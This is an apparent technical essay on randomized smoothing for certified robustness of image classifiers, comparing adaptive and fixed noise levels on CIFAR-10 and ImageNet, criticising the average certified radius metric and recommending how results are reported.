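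The zeros for σ = 0.5 at large radii occur because 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6. About 30,000 unanimous copies could certify a radius of 1.75. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* uses 100,000 copies and reports that various classifiers with σ = 0.5 certify between 5% and 23% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. However, 30,000 copies would take roughly 42 seconds per image on Sun and colleagues' hardware, compared with 22.6 seconds for the adaptive system. With equal computing time, the adaptive system therefore keeps its advantage over σ = 0.5 at a radius of 1.75.

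Another missing baseline is a fixed σ between 0.5 and 1.0. Sun and colleagues also trained selectors for other lists of noise levels, without tuning the classifier. A system choosing between 0.5 and 0.625 beat the one choosing among 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 at every radius up to 1.75. It certified 42.9% against 41.3% at radius 0.5, and 7.4% against 4.7% at radius 1.75. Two levels this similar leave little room for adaptation, so a single σ of about 0.6 might do equally well. Testing this would take little compute, because a diffusion model can remove other amounts of noise without retraining, as Carlini and colleagues note.

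Among comparisons where neither side is tuned, the list of 0.25 and 0.5 is the most favourable to adaptation. It certifies 78.4% at radius 0, almost five points more than a fixed σ of 0.5, and is about one point ahead at radius 0.25. It is one to three points behind between radii 0.5 and 1.25, and nearly equal at 1.5. Someone who cares mostly about clean images might accept this trade-off.

On ImageNet, the adaptive system chooses between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0:

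| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Adaptive, untuned | Adaptive, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4 | 74.4 | 56.0 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 54.6 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 40.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 15.6 | 17.0 |

Here a fixed σ of 0.5 beats the tuned adaptive system at every radius up to 1.5, and σ = 1.0 beats it at 2.0. Some of the differences are tiny. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images, so 74.4% and 74.0% would be two images apart. The seven-point gap at radius 2.0 is harder to attribute to chance. To support a radius of 2.0, the selector must give almost 98% of its votes to the same noise level, and it probably falls short on many images that σ = 1.0 alone would certify.

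### What adaptation gained

Sun and colleagues instead emphasise their comparison with the cascade. On CIFAR-10 their tuned system certifies about 19% more images than the cascade at radius 0.5, 24% more at 0.75 and 21% more at 1.0. These relative gains equal 7.4, 7.0 and 4.4 percentage points. At radius 0 the cascade is 5.4 points ahead. The gains show progress among adaptive methods, but an untuned fixed σ of 0.5 does better than both systems at the three nonzero radii.

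On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' method has a larger reported advantage over the cascade, certifying roughly 1.5 times as many images at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But the cascade's figures come from Jeong and Shin's paper, which uses a different classifier. With a fixed σ of 0.5 and no fine-tuning, that classifier certified 38.6% of images at radius 1.0, while Sun and colleagues' classifier certified 52.4%. The stronger classifier alone therefore certifies 1.36 times as many images at that radius, which probably explains much of the advantage.

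Dual Randomized Smoothing does cover a wider range of radii with one classifier. It classifies 71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 0 and certifies 6% at radius 2.0. The fixed classifiers with similar or better accuracy at radius 0 certify nothing at 2.0, and the one that reaches 2.0 classifies fewer than half of the images correctly. Users who need both this accuracy at radius 0 and some certificates at 2.0 have a reason to use the selector, but σ = 0.5 is simpler, faster and usually better for those who don't need certificates above 1.6.

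Jeong and Shin tested their cascade against fixed noise with the same classifier and the same fine-tuned diffusion model on both sides. Their CIFAR-10 results, again in percent and with 10,000 copies, are:

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.25 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Fixed, 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
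| Cascade, 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Cascade, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

The two-level cascade gains ten points at radius 0 over a fixed σ of 0.5 and loses almost nothing at larger radii. A cascade tries smaller levels only when its largest σ gives no certificate, so it can never do worse than that σ alone, apart from chance differences between samples, such as 14.9% against 15.3% at radius 1.5.

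However, the three-level cascade can do much worse than its smaller levels used alone. It is 13 points behind a fixed σ of 0.5 at radius 0.5 and more than 7 points behind at radius 1.0, because it often stops too early. The same cascade looks like a large improvement when compared with a fixed σ of 1.0, so the result depends on the baseline. On average, it takes about 1.5 times as long as one fixed σ.

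### How the average certified radius can mislead

When curves cross, the usual single-number summary is the average certified radius (ACR). It can be misleading because a few easy inputs with very large radii can outweigh many inputs on which the classifier fails.

Suppose there are ten test images and σ = 1. One classifier labels all ten correctly, each with a lower bound of 0.69 on the winning vote share, so each has a radius of 0.5 and the ACR is 0.5. Another labels only two correctly, but with a lower bound of 0.9987, which gives each a radius of 3.0. Its ACR is (3.0 + 3.0) / 10 = 0.6, which is higher than the first classifier's even though it mislabels eight of the ten images.

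The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, in the CIFAR-10 results for Dual Randomized Smoothing. The tuned adaptive system certifies fewer images than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.25, but its ACR is higher, at about 0.63 compared with 0.61. These ACRs are estimates of the area under straight lines joining the points in the table, and they leave out radii above 2.5.

Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, which makes the imbalance worse. At σ = 1, raising an image's vote share from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.03 to its radius, while raising it from 0.989 to 0.999 adds 0.80. Raising a share from 0.10 to 0.49 adds nothing, since the image still has no certificate. Training for a high ACR therefore puts little weight on improving a hard image until it is almost classified correctly.

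*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a classifier that always gives the same label can reach any average certified radius (ACR), however large, if the tester draws enough noisy copies of each image. The classifier labels every copy the same way, so each image that truly belongs to that class receives the largest radius the test can certify. That maximum grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

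The ranking of two classifiers can reverse more than once as the number of noisy copies changes. In the paper's example, the inputs are split evenly between two classes, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. The first classifier always gives the same label. The second correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

| Noisy copies | ACR, always the same label | ACR, 90% of copies correct |
|---|---|---|
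| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier is always ahead, even though it misclassifies half of the inputs and the other classifier misclassifies none.

### Raising the average by ignoring hard images

The paper also surveys 13 works from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 to see whether this weakness has affected research. Ten of them trained or modified a model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

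The experiments then deliberately raise ACR by favouring easy images. The method starts with ordinary training on Gaussian noise. Partway through, it permanently discards every training image for which the classifier labels too few noisy copies correctly, which removes 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 1.0. It then trains more often on images with large radii and searches for noise that still fools the classifier on easy images. CAT-RS, in the table, was the previous best method by ACR.

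| Training at σ = 1.0 | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Favouring easy images | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The recipe has the highest ACR, but its accuracy at radius 0 is almost ten percentage points lower than that of plain Gaussian training. Its lead over CAT-RS is unconvincing at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, where its average ACR over three runs (0.561 and 0.759) is practically the same as that of CAT-RS (0.562 and 0.757).

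The higher ACR reflects a real improvement at large radii, as the paper acknowledges. Discarding hard images is also not always harmful. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone raised the ACR from 0.562 to 0.627 and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.7% to 49.5%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell by only 0.3 points. Most of the loss at radius 0 came instead from the search for misleading noise. ACR cannot distinguish an improvement that loses few images from one that loses many.

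### Averages with a cap

Nurlanov and colleagues also report an average for ACERT, but part of the criticism doesn't apply to it because they cap every radius at ε_max and compute it with IBP. IBP doesn't use sampling, so the number of noisy copies cannot change the ranking and the steep rise of Φ⁻¹ has no effect. The cap also prevents a classifier that always gives the same label from reaching an arbitrarily high score. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier gets exactly 10% of the cap, far below the 41.8% that ACERT reached on CIFAR-10.

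A network can still trade robustness on hard images for robustness on easy ones, but on a smaller scale. With the CIFAR-10 cap of 8.8/255, one image at the cap contributes as much as 22 images with a radius of 0.4/255, so a network could give up robustness on those 22 images and make up for it with a single image.

The cap can also determine which network ranks higher. Suppose one network has a radius of 4/255 on every image, and another has a radius of 10/255 on half of the images and is wrong on the rest. With a cap of 6/255, the averages are 4/255 and 3/255, so the first network ranks higher. With a cap of 8.8/255, they are 4/255 and 4.4/255, so the second does. Comparing networks at the same clean accuracy, as Nurlanov and colleagues also do, rules out gains that come from misclassifying more images, but not gains that come from shrinking the radii of fragile images that the network still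 labels correctly.

### What to report

The basic result should be the full curve of certified accuracy for the adaptive system and for each fixed σ, up to the largest radius that the number of copies allows. The fixed σ values should include some that fall between the values the adaptive system can choose from. The curves should be reported with the number of copies, α, the fine-tuning used for the adaptive and fixed systems, and the average time per image.

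Clean accuracy should be reported separately from certified accuracy at radius 0, because an image whose correct label wins with less than half of the votes counts toward clean accuracy but not toward certified accuracy. With one-step noise removal at σ = 2.0 on ImageNet, Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 46.8% and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 26.8%.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* suggests publishing the distribution of the correct label's vote share p, measured with many copies, so that readers can estimate certified accuracy for any number of copies without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, 100 copies and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a true share of about 0.81. With the paper's own classifier, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach that share, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. In an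 adaptive system, p alone no longer determines the radius, so the record for each image should contain the chosen σ, the correct label's vote share at that σ and the selector's vote share.

Breaking results down by difficulty shows which inputs an improvement harms. When Shpilevskiy and colleagues replaced a single prediction per noise draw with a majority of five, certified accuracy at radius 0 rose from 27.6% to 32.0% at σ = 2.0, but clean accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.8%. They explain that voting strengthens whichever label is already ahead, which helps on easy images, where that label is usually right, but can push hard images towards a wrong label. The drop in clean accuracy is only two of the 250 test images, but it also occurred with DensePure, from 58.0% to 55.2% at σ = 1.5.

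It is best to group images by difficulty using a third classifier outside the comparison. If the fixed baseline's radii define the groups, the easy group will include some images on which that baseline was lucky, and any other classifier will seem to lose robustness on that group.

Results by class matter because classes tolerate very different amounts of noise. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Jeong and Shin found the smallest noise level σ at which the classifier labels fewer than half of the noisy copies correctly. Ships tolerate much more noise than most other classes, possibly because the classifier can recognise the sea around them. An adaptive system could therefore raise its average mainly by giving ships more noise.

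Even curves for each class show only net changes, not which images lost their certificates. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the fixed σ = 0.5 classifier certifies 4,946 of the 10,000 images and the tuned adaptive system certifies 4,655. The adaptive system might have lost 291 images and gained none, or lost 1,291 and gained 1,000. One can distinguish these cases by sorting the images at each radius into four groups: certified by both systems, only by the fixed one, only by the adaptive one, or by neither. A user can then check whether the images certified only by the fixed classifier have something in common, such as a class, a dark background or a rare viewpoint.

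Some images would change groups even if both systems used the same fixed σ, because training and sampling involve chance. To estimate how many, one can retrain the fixed classifier with another random seed and sort the images in the same way.
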